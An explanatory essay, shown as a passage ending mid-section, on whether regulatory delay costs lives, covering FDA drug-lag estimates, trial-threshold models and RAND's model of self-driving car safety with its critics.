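# Does delay kill? Cost-of-delay arguments from self-driving cars to frontier AI

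## Where the argument comes from: delayed drugs and the "invisible graveyard"

Defenders of a cost-of-delay argument hold that anyone who postpones a useful technology should count the people who die because it reaches them too late, just as they should count deaths caused by a dangerous product. Critics of American drug regulation developed the argument in the 1970s. Later writers applied it to automated vehicles (which drive themselves with no human ready to take over), the review of medical AI, and proposals for slowing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Advocates of precaution argue that some harms are so large, or so hard to undo, that waiting is worthwhile despite the deaths it causes. Drugs are a good starting point because the arithmetic is simple and critics have had fifty years to examine it.

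In November 1981 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve any new drug before it can be sold in the United States, approved timolol for a new use, preventing second heart attacks. Timolol is a beta blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The FDA estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. The trial behind the decision had been published seven months earlier. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, Sam Kazman asks how many people died waiting for the FDA to approve a drug that will now save lives, a question almost nobody raises when such approvals are announced.

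The answer has a standard form:

cost of delay = baseline toll × avertable share × length of delay

The baseline toll is the number of deaths each year without the technology. The avertable share is the fraction of those deaths that earlier arrival would prevent, which depends on how well the technology works and how many people would use it. Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year, and a drug prevents 40 percent of deaths among those who take it. If half the patients would take it, the avertable share is 20 percent, and a two-year delay results in 50,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 20,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. Disputes over such estimates are about the avertable share and when to start counting the delay.

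### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The law that lengthened American drug approval followed from a case in which caution had worked. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The next year doctors in West Germany noticed an epidemic of birth defects. Worldwide, the drug left about 10,000 babies with severely malformed limbs and other defects. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for her decision. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) estimates that approval would have added 10,000 American casualties if scaled from the worldwide rate, or 19,000 if scaled from the West German rate.

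Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 without a dissenting vote. Manufacturers had been required since 1938 to show that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to show that it worked. The amendments also removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency power over how companies ran their clinical trials.

In *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), the clinical pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna pointed out that the old law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, and that the new requirements would not have stopped a drug like it. Proof that a sedative works does not show what it does to a fetus. Gieringer calls the FDA's success largely a matter of luck, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the defects. On this account, American babies were spared because the application was still pending when the news arrived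 from Europe. That is a real benefit of waiting, but a country can have it only while other countries do not wait.

Approval slowed sharply afterwards. The average time from first filing to approval rose from seven months before 1962 to thirty months by 1967, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a page on FDAReview.org, which argues for cutting back the agency's powers. The number of innovative new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s.

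### Measuring the drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to estimate the harm done by the amendments. His 1973 study used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model of how many new drugs companies would introduce each year. The most important of its three variables was the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because a drug then took about two years to develop. The model predicted that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if Congress had changed nothing, but the actual average was 16. Peltzman also looked for a compensating fall in the proportion of new drugs that were useless, and found little sign of one.

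According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman put the net loss at $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, and Milton Friedman brought the findings to a general audience in a *Newsweek* column. But the study has two weaknesses. It attributes the whole slowdown to regulation, although the decline began some months before the amendments took effect, foreign countries saw a similar one, and drug companies may have voluntarily grown more careful after thalidomide. It also infers a drug's benefit from what people spend on it, which is a doubtful guide because worthless patent medicines once made fortunes. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, later also found that regulation had reduced the rate of new drug introductions, by 60 percent. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* used newer evidence and found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of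 Covid vaccines in 2020.

William Wardell avoided the problem of the missing counterfactual by using another country as the comparison. If a drug was on sale in Britain but not in the United States, nobody needed a model to show that it could exist. The term "drug lag" first appeared in print in a paper for a pharmacology congress in San Francisco in July 1972. Wardell (1978), in *A Close Inspection of the 'Calm Look'*, counted new drugs in nine areas of medicine and found that between 1972 and 1976 Britain had gained 43 that the United States lacked, while the United States had gained 14 that Britain lacked. In the decade before, the ratio was higher, at 3.4 to 1.

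The FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, replied that new drugs reach every country at different times and that innovation had slowed everywhere. Neither point explains why one country so consistently comes second. The agency's own head of drug review, Richard Crout, had already told the Senate in 1974 that the lag was real. Crout defended it as an expected result of high standards and said it involved no important therapeutic gains.

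A delay causes deaths only if the delayed drugs are important. Wardell and Lasagna offered sleeping pills as a counterexample to the claim that the delayed drugs were unimportant. Britain had approved a much safer kind of sleeping pill five years before the United States did. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills killed at least 3,700 Americans over those five years. The safer pill had captured a third of the market in New Zealand, so they reckoned that a third of the deaths were preventable. They took this third, the avertable share, from observed use rather than assuming that every patient would switch.

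### The beta blocker estimates

Beta blockers became the standard example, and Gieringer's treatment of timolol shows how the calculation works. He starts from the FDA's estimate of 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The seven months between the trial's publication and the drug's approval give about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence for beta blockers from as early as 1974, and a delay of seven years gives 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. The second total is more than ten times the first only because the delay is counted from an earlier date.

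Other writers have used different inputs for the same family of drugs and the same agency. The economist Walter Williams, in a column in The Patriot Post (2018), started from 17,000 lives a year and estimated as many as 100,000 deaths. Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, counts a three-year lag behind Britain and estimates about 30,000.

During much of the seven years counted from 1974, researchers were still finding out which beta blockers worked. By the mid-1970s, trials of two other beta blockers, practolol and alprenolol, had shown a fall of about 40 percent in deaths during the first year or two after a heart attack. No such trial existed for propranolol, the only beta blocker then on sale in the United States, and a $25 million government study could not produce results before 1982. Blaming the FDA for all seven years assumes that the agency should have acted on the first good results.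 Perhaps it should have, but those results included the ones for practolol. Wardell thought practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year, but it turned out to have toxic effects in long-term use, which were discovered only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain. British doctors ended up giving it only by injection in hospital. Wardell knew this and judged that, with proper use, the side effects would be trivial compared with the benefit. Still, an estimate of what the delay did should include both the deaths practolol could have prevented and the harm it could have caused.

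Gieringer also tried to estimate the lives lost to delay across all drugs. He took the fall in death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases such as stroke and pneumonia, asked medical experts how much of it was due to drugs, and assumed that a delay in approval would have pushed the whole benefit back by the same amount. On this assumption, if a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year arrives a year late, 1,000 lives are lost. The result is 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade, depending on the length of the delay. He compared this with the harm that FDA caution had prevented, which he estimated from drug accidents in countries with laxer rules at about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in a bad case. His estimate of the harm from delay is low in two respects, because it leaves out people whom a drug would have saved from disability and drugs that companies never developed because approval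 cost too much.

### Two errors and who gets the blame

A regulator can make a false approval, which lets through something harmful or useless, or a false rejection, which holds back something beneficial. Delay is a false rejection that is later corrected. Statisticians call false approvals type I errors and false rejections type II errors. The labels are easy to confuse, and *FDA Policies Kill* (Williams, 2018) reverses them.

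The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* describes a hypothetical case in which a new drug makes a child gravely ill. Television crews film the child's hospital bed and later interview the parents, and the officials who approved the drug are blamed. When a patient dies of a heart attack that an unapproved drug might have prevented, the death is recorded as a heart attack, and the family does not know that the delay may have contributed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, but that hearings to criticise its approvals were too frequent to count. An official who wants to keep out of trouble will therefore ask for one more study,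 even if the delay causes more deaths than the study prevents.

This explanation is persuasive, but the asymmetry does not always hold. Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, and the FDA responded with a fast track for important drugs. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the agency's headquarters for access to experimental treatments. Patients who know they are dying, and know of a drug that might help, are visible. The argument works best for conditions like heart disease, where no one can identify the people a drug would save, even afterwards.

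Those people are the "invisible graveyard". The idea is older than the name. In 1975, Wardell and Lasagna complained that deaths from failing to introduce a drug went "unremarked", while a new drug that killed as many people would count as a major disaster. Williams titled a 2010 column "Invisible Victims", part of which is reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), and by December 2018 he was explaining "invisible graveyard" to his readers as an existing term. During the Covid pandemic, the phrase became associated with the economist Alex Tabarrok, a long-standing critic of the FDA. Ceonzo credits him with it in *The FDA's Invisible Graveyard During the Pandemic*. Tabarrok may well have done the most to spread the phrase, but it remains unclear who used it first.

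The argument has since spread from drugs to self-driving cars and AI. Seliger (2023), who was dying of cancer with possible treatments just out of reach, wrote in *If you're involved in drug development and have first-hand knowledge of the FDA's torpor, get in touch* that he knew of at least three people working on books about the invisible graveyard. R Street Institute's *Slow approval of self-driving cars is costing lives* applies the reasoning to automated vehicles. In 2026, Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opened with the example of beta blockers to argue against requiring government approval of AI models before their release.

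### How strict should a trial be?

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give a formal answer to the question of how cautious regulators should be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out this answer in a working paper of the same title.

Suppose that a trial gives a new drug to *n* patients and a placebo to another *n*. Researchers boil the difference between the groups down to one number, *Z*, and the regulator approves the drug if *Z* exceeds a threshold *λ*. By convention the threshold is 1.96, at which a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. That percentage is the same whether the drug is for pancreatic cancer or for a mild complaint, and Montazerhodjat and Lo see no good reason for it. They look instead for the trial size and threshold that do the least expected harm. With even odds that the drug works, the expected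 harm is

½ [ *c*₁(*Nα* + *n*) + *c*₂*N*(*β* + *γn*) ]

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease, *α* the chance of a false approval if the drug is useless, and *β* the chance of a false rejection if it works. The harm per patient is *c*₁ for a false approval and *c*₂ for a false rejection. The *n* on its own counts the trial patients who take a useless drug with side effects. The term *γn* is the harm from delay, because each further patient in the trial postpones a working drug for everyone with the disease.

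Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate the two harms from public data on the burden of disease. For *c*₂, they add the deaths from a disease to the years people live with disability because of it, and divide by the number of people who have it or died of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. For *c*₁, they use the corresponding figure for the adverse effects of medical treatment, 0.07. By these figures, wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug is about ten times as bad per patient as wrongly approving one.

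For a trial of given size, the threshold that minimises the expected harm is *λ* = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*, where *d* is the average value of *Z* when the drug works. The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.83 under the model's assumption about how strong a working drug is. So *λ* = 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. (Montazerhodjat and Lo report 0.587; the gap is rounding.) At that threshold a useless drug would pass 27.9 percent of the time, about eleven times as often as under the convention. Other diseases come out very differently:

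| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 percent threshold is far too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. For ischemic heart disease, the disease in the beta blocker story, it is close to right. The model therefore gives little support to the view that regulators should have accepted weaker evidence in that case, though it doesn't rule out that they were slow to act on the evidence they had.

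The assumption of even odds matters a lot, because most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If only one candidate in ten works, the ratio *c*₂/*c*₁ in the formula shrinks by a factor of nine, and with the same trial size the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer drops from 27.9 percent to between 8 and 9 percent. This is still more than three times the convention, so the main point holds in a much milder form. Practice has changed less than theory. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, but *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment that the draft's first proposed approach to designing a trial is to calibrate it to the type I error rate.

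### The case for slow approval

False approvals kill too. The journalist David Willman documented several from the late 1990s, when the FDA approved drugs despite warnings from its own specialists or bad signs in the trials. The blood pressure drug Posicor, approved in June 1997, was off the market a year later, and reports to the agency named it as a suspect in 100 deaths. The antibiotic Raxar was a suspect in 13 deaths, and the diet drug Redux in 123. These reports don't prove that the drugs caused the deaths, and even at face value the numbers are small compared with the beta blocker estimates, but they do show that hasty approval harms people. Unsafe drugs can also reach many patients before they are withdrawn. A study reproduced by PNHP, an organisation of physicians, found that doctors prescribed 17 such drugs at 112 million office visits over 18 years. The study recommends that the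 FDA reconsider the policies that encourage rapid approval.

It is harder to say whether faster approval makes drugs more dangerous. Gieringer himself reports that Oraflex, an arthritis drug that went through the new fast track, came off the market in 1982 after dozens of deaths, most of them in Britain. But a 1995 comparison cited by FDAReview.org found that safety withdrawals came to about 3 percent of approved drugs in the United States, 3 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Britain, although both European countries had approved more drugs over the period. Withdrawals were therefore not much more common in the quicker countries, which is decent evidence against a large effect. It is not conclusive, because a country withdraws only the drugs whose harm it detects, and detection varied. In 1971, for example, the United States produced a quarter as many reports of adverse drug reactions as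 Canada did.

Beta blockers may also have caused deaths. Hawkes (2013), in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, reports an analysis by researchers at Imperial College London of a guideline that told doctors to give the drugs around non-cardiac operations. The guideline relied heavily on a trial led by a researcher whose work has since been discredited. The drugs were already on the market, so no regulatory delay stood in the way. If the analysis is right, the guideline led to up to 10,000 deaths in Britain, as many as the number of lives Wardell had expected practolol to save each year in the United States.

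A more basic objection is that the critics choose their examples from drugs that turned out to work. Timolol is famous because it worked. If its trial had failed, nobody would now count the years in which patients went without it. Most candidates fail, so most of the drugs a regulator delays would have saved no one, and the regulator cannot tell in advance which ones will work. The expected harm from delaying an untested drug is therefore the harm from delaying a successful one multiplied by the chance of success. This objection no longer applies once a good trial has shown that the drug works, which is why Gieringer's seven-month figure is much better supported than his seven-year one.

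### What the estimates must assume

Every estimate of this kind assumes that doctors would have used the drug as soon as they could, which they often would not have done. Drugs for high blood pressure became available in the 1950s, but in a survey of 1960–62 only about 12 percent of people with the condition had it under control, and use rose sharply only after a public education campaign in the 1970s. Gieringer concedes that earlier approval might have changed little in such a case, though he suspects that FDA limits on labels and advertising partly caused the slow uptake.

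The estimates must also account for what patients would otherwise have taken. American doctors in the 1970s could legally have prescribed propranolol after a heart attack, since the law lets them use an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. Few were willing to do so without official backing or a completed trial. Any who did would have reduced the number of deaths attributable to the lack of timolol.

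It also matters whether we count deaths or life-years. A person whom a beta blocker saves from a second heart attack has a damaged heart and may die of it some years later, while a child whom a vaccine saves from polio may live another seventy years. Counting life-years instead of deaths would give more weight to saving the child.

Lastly, the comparison needs a limit on the damage a false approval can do, which Gieringer takes from the historical record. In the accidents he lists between 1950 and 1980, new drugs killed about 5,100 people worldwide and disabled some 18,000. In each case, doctors could stop prescribing the drug once they recognised the harm.

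## The case that waiting for safer automated vehicles costs lives

The wait for timolol kept it from patients but did not change the drug, which worked as well in 1981 as it had in 1974. Automated vehicles differ because their makers use what the cars record on the road to improve the software. A rule that keeps the cars off the road may therefore also keep them from becoming safer. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the nonprofit RAND Corporation, built this possibility into a model of American road deaths. In their November 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, they concluded that waiting for nearly perfect cars could in some cases lead to more than half a million additional deaths.

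RAND made the argument before it had numerical estimates. Its *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that waiting for perfect cars leaves very imperfect human drivers at the wheel in the meantime, and that perfection might be unattainable or too expensive for any manufacturer. That same year Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked a symposium how many lives the country might lose by waiting. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents the model as an answer to that question.

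### The arithmetic of road deaths

The core of the calculation is a single line:

deaths = miles × human death rate × (1 − automated share × safety gain)

The miles are all those driven in a year, and the human death rate is deaths per mile when people drive. The automated share is the fraction of miles that automated vehicles drive, and the safety gain is the fraction by which their death rate is lower than the human rate. This formula has the same structure as the drug formula, because miles times the human death rate gives the baseline toll, and the automated share times the safety gain gives the avertable share.

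NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025. Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. If automated vehicles had driven a tenth of those miles and been 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would have saved about 366 lives that year (36,640 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they had been 80 percent safer, they would have saved about 2,930.

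Both numbers are small compared with total road deaths, because people would still drive nine out of ten miles. To save many lives, automated cars must be much safer and also drive a large share of all miles. Cars that were 90 percent safer and drove 80 percent of miles would save about 26,400 lives a year, but a country where people keep their cars for a decade or more cannot reach that share quickly. A delay therefore causes few additional deaths in its first years. Most of them come decades later, when automated cars are still spreading but would have been common and very safe without the delay.

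### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that calculates, from the user's guesses, how many people would die each year with and without automated vehicles. For a future without them, the user enters how fast total driving grows and how much safer or more dangerous ordinary cars become. For the automated vehicles, the user enters when they go on sale, how fast and how far they spread, whether they lead people to drive more, how safe they are at first, how safe they become, and whether owners can upgrade the ones they already have. If owners can't upgrade, each car keeps the faults of its year of manufacture until someone scraps it.

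Kalra and Groves compared three policies. One allows the sale of automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other two delay sales until the vehicles are 75 percent or 90 percent safer. They compared the policies across 500 scenarios that combined different assumptions about automated and human-driven cars.

In the short run (about 15 years), the 10 percent policy saved more lives than either stricter policy in nearly all the scenarios. The size of the saving is less clear. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) summarises it as thousands of lives, but the passage it quotes from the report allows for hundreds of thousands. The higher figure would require extremely fast adoption, since at the present rate about 550,000 people in total would die on American roads over 15 years.

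Over 30 years or more, the 10 percent policy was never worse than waiting. At best, waiting led to about the same number of deaths, and in many scenarios it led to over half a million more.

Kalra and Groves chose the ranges covered by their 500 scenarios, which are neither forecasts nor a random sample. A result that holds in all 500 survives changes within those ranges, but the ranges could all share a mistaken assumption. *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017) reported two early reactions. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", while Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that its statistical arguments made good sense. They can both be right. Because so much depends on the modellers' choices, it is also relevant that Kalra's husband was a co-founder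 and the president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had any influence on the work.

### Which assumption carries the result

RAND's article describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035 and drive 80 percent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

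A simplified version of RAND's calculation assumes that 36,640 people a year would die without automated vehicles, and that adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's dates. Early introduction then saves about 770,000 lives by 2070, and late introduction saves about 396,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes that Americans will drive more, but early introduction still saves about 1.9 times as many lives as waiting, as in RAND's calculation.

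Hardly any of those lives come from the head start in safety itself. If the cars of 2020 stayed only 10 percent safer for their first 15 years, they would save about 8,200 people in that time. The rest depends on what happens to the cars afterwards, as the same calculation shows when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070, sale from 2020 | Lives saved by 2070, sale once 90% safer | Advantage of early sale |
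|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's dates (the wait ends in 2040) | 770,000 | 396,000 | 374,000 |
| Cars sold early never get beyond 10% safer | 88,000 | 396,000 | −308,000 |
| Cars become 90% safer by 2035 without wide use | 770,000 | 528,000 | 242,000 |
| Cars become 90% safer by 2025 without wide use | 789,000 | 791,000 | about zero |
| As in the row above, but the safer cars spread no faster | 789,000 | 660,000 | 129,000 |

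If selling the cars early did not improve them and left the country with mediocre ones, waiting would be much the better policy. If simulation or small test fleets could improve the cars as fast as mass use does, the wait would end in 2035 and lead to about a third fewer lost lives. If they could do it in five years, waiting would cause no net loss of life, because buyers' greater trust would make up for the lost time. Kalra and Groves say waiting might be harmless if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but they call this implausible.

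The last row shows a second effect of deployment, separate from learning. Automated cars start to spread only once people can buy them, so waiting five years delays their spread by five years unless the better cars catch on faster. This part of the argument is harder to dispute than the claim about learning.

### Do the cars need mass use to improve?

The software learns from examples, and a small fleet encounters few of the rare ones that matter most. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, while Americans drive nearly 8 billion miles every day. Groves told Mozes that nearly perfect cars may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment, and Kalra said that with it, cars that were only just better than humans when introduced could become "much better, much faster."

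But nine months before the report came out, Kalra's testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), described another way to learn. In "shadow mode", which Tesla had announced the year before, a person drives the car while the software receives the car's sensor data and decides what it would do. The car does not carry out those decisions, so nobody is exposed to the software's mistakes. Engineers then look for places where the software and the driver disagreed. Because the method works on cars that customers already own, a company can gather data in weeks or months that a test fleet would need decades to collect.

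Kalra also noted that nobody had validated shadow mode, that it may be expensive, and that it is no use to a company without ordinary cars on the road. Another weakness is that other road users respond to the human driver's actions. If the software would have pulled out in front of a lorry, shadow mode records that decision but not whether the lorry would have braked.

Experience since 2017 suggests an answer somewhere between the two. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* estimates that cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, endanger people 80 to 90 percent less often than human drivers do. If that is roughly right, Waymo has made its cars far safer than the average driver while driving a tiny fraction of American miles, which is close to the condition that RAND called implausible. But this took well over a decade,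 and the cars did much of their learning on public roads. Developers therefore seem to need real traffic to make the cars this safe, but they don't seem to need to sell them to everyone when they are only 10 percent safer.

### Nobody can check for 10 percent

A policy of allowing cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers also requires showing that they are safer, which is very hard to do beforehand because deaths are so rare per mile. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 384 deaths in 35 billion miles, while a fleet that was 10 percent safer would cause about 346. The difference becomes larger than chance would easily produce only at around that distance. Americans drive 35 billion miles in about four days, but a test fleet could never drive that far. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a difference in injuries could be detected sooner,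 but a car that reduces injuries may not reduce deaths by the same proportion.

Kalra similarly told Congress that nobody had a practical and proven way to establish the cars' safety before widespread use, although it would be easy to establish afterwards. She recommended widening their use in stages, as they met increasingly strict criteria. She also said that one could argue for allowing cars slightly *worse* than the average driver if early use would improve them quickly enough. Their safety gain in the formula would be negative. Allowing cars that were 10 percent more dangerous to drive a tenth of all miles would kill about 366 more people a year, in the expectation of saving many more later.

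Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that Kalra's suggestion makes present road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones, and that the benefit may never arrive. This is a good objection, but it has less force against the 10 percent policy, under which the cars are already safer than average when they go on sale, provided their safety has been measured correctly.

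### Koopman on cheaper remedies and the average driver

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years and is the main author of an industry safety standard for them. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he warned Congress against a "manufactured urgency" about road deaths. He said there was no evidence yet that automated driving would reduce them, and that the technology might need another five or another 25 years to mature.

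He also argued that there are cheaper ways to save the same people. Governments could act against drunk and distracted driving, get more people to wear seat belts, build safer roads and make public transport more attractive. Carmakers could fit more cars with automatic emergency braking, which is already proven to work. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, makes the same point and argues that it holds even if robotaxis prove safer. Recent figures give this some support. NHTSA's count of annual deaths fell by almost 6,600 between 2021 and 2025, while automated vehicles drove almost none of the miles. That is more than twice as many lives as automated vehicles would save each year if they were 80 percent safer than human drivers and did a tenth of all driving. Some of that fall, though, only reversed a sharp rise during the pandemic.

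One reply to Koopman is that a country can promote both seat belts and automated vehicles, so having one remedy is no reason to hold back the other. Governments have also failed to adopt many of the cheap remedies that have been available for years. Carmakers could limit the speed of new cars or stop drunk people from starting them, but American law requires neither. People may buy automated vehicles for convenience and get the safety benefit as well. Koopman's point still affects the size of the estimate, because if other measures reduce road deaths, automated vehicles have fewer left to prevent and each year of delay leads to fewer deaths. It is also an argument against giving the industry public money or legal favours in the name of safety, as Congress was considering.

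The comparison with the average driver is more problematic, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, in old cars, on bad roads and in snow. Kalra's testimony reports that alcohol is a factor in 29 percent of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the human death rate would be about 71 percent of its current level. A car 10 percent safer than the present average would have a death rate at 90 percent of that level, about 27 percent higher than a sober driver's. This exaggerates the difference a little, because alcohol does not cause every crash in which it is a factor. Still, a careful driver who bought such a car could be worse off.

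Supporters of the cars answer that drunk drivers are exactly the drivers the cars should replace. In a filing to the regulator, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asks readers to imagine every drunk driver in the back seat of an automated vehicle instead. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed nearly 9,100 people in 2014. The argument is strong for robotaxis outside bars at closing time, but weak for an expensive private car if its buyers are mostly sober commuters. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it uses one human death rate for everybody. It should use the death rate of the drivers the cars replace, which could be well above or well below the average.

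Koopman and Widen add that new cars come with better equipment. They imagine a fleet of automated vehicles that is 10 percent safer than ordinary traffic only because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer drives worse than a person would in the same car, but the automatic braking makes up for this in the comparison with ordinary traffic. Something like this may already have happened with driver assistance, which still needs a human to supervise it. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which the adjusted crash rate was 11 percent higher with one such feature switched on than with it off, although the cars were still said to be much safer than the national fleet.

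### Who bears the risk?

RAND's calculation counts every death equally, but Koopman thinks the public will not and should not. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated vehicles replace all human drivers overnight and annual deaths drop from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the dead are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars running red lights. In a milder example, wealthy passengers ride in perfect safety while the risk to pedestrians triples. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 gives about 22,600, so total deaths would still fall by almost half, but people who cannot afford the cars would bear all of the remaining risk.

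A supporter of the cost-of-delay argument will reply that the 30,000 people saved in the first example are as real as the children, even though nobody can name them. Koopman expects the headline about dead schoolchildren to get far more attention than the one about lives saved. He is probably right, but that doesn't mean the public would be judging well.

Even so, public reaction affects how many people the cars save. Kalra said that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, potentially causing the greatest loss of life of all. In the simplified calculation, if a backlash took the cars off the market until 2045, introducing them early would save about 120,000 fewer lives than waiting until 2040. *The Enemy of Good* therefore suggests that a middle ground between 10 percent and near perfection may save the most lives, and does not recommend the 10 percent policy that it found best.

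Koopman has moved towards the same position from the opposing side. He wants cars to meet several separate requirements, including a death rate no worse than that of comparable human drivers, no substantial added risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to traffic laws. Once they meet all of these, he sees no reason to hold out for perfection. The remaining dispute is over cars that save lives overall but fail one of the requirements. Koopman would keep them off the road until their makers fix the fault, while by the logic of RAND's calculation they should be allowed to drive in the meantime. If the makers can fix it in months, the formula gives a low death toll for waiting. If the cars would drive a tenth of all miles and are 10 percent safer, a six-month delay means about 180 more deaths, plus any that result from pushing back adoption.

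One of his requirements concerns the amount of driving, because cheap robotaxis may draw people away from buses and trains, which are safer, or lead them to take trips they would not have made. If every car were automated and 10 percent safer, an 11 percent rise in miles would cancel the gain. If the cars were 80 percent safer, driving would have to increase fivefold to cancel it. RAND's model allows for extra driving, but the user has to guess how much. A reader of Koopman's essay objected that new trips also benefit the people who make them, and that a country could cut deaths by enforcing a 40-mile-per-hour limit on its motorways but would not want to.

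### Cummings on errors in the code

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, questions whether removing the driver would eliminate human error. Advocates often cite a finding that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, and RAND's publications put the figure at "more than 90 percent". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings points out that NHTSA warned against this reading in the report that contains the 94 percent figure. The driver's mistake was the last event in a chain that might also include poor lighting or a badly designed road. Programmers also make mistakes. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's laser sensors had located the bus correctly, but the software rejected their data.

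Cummings is right about the statistic, but RAND's result does not depend on it, because RAND assumes the safety gain in its model rather than deriving it from the causes of past crashes. Her argument bears on how believable that assumption is. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* quotes a similar April 2024 warning from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that policymakers should not assume fully automated vehicles will necessarily reduce deaths. A measured crash record can answer this worry, unlike a list of human failings.

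A defective software update also affects every car in a company's fleet at once, whereas one person's bad driving doesn't make other people drive badly. Similarly, a power cut that disables the traffic lights could disrupt hundreds of automated cars in the same minute. Koopman and Widen call this the other side of fleet-wide learning. A good record over many miles is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for the same number of independent drivers. But the company can also withdraw a defective update from every car, which limits the damage.

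Cummings says it is irresponsible to demand a ban on self-driving cars, or even a pause. She believes the most important testing happens in the real world, which is close to Kalra's view of learning. She calls for regulators who understand the technology and set the conditions under which companies may use it.

### Widen on the comparison with Covid vaccines

In *Autonomous Vehicles, COVID Vaccines & The Narrative of Exceptions*, published by JURIST, the law professor William Widen gives several reasons why the comparison between automated vehicles and Covid vaccines fails. He was writing around the time the FDA gave full approval to Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, months after the agency's acting head had said that the vaccines met its standards. About 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid, and a *New York Times* newsletter argued that the delay had been harmful. Companies developing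 automated vehicles were similarly describing road deaths as an epidemic that justified moving fast.

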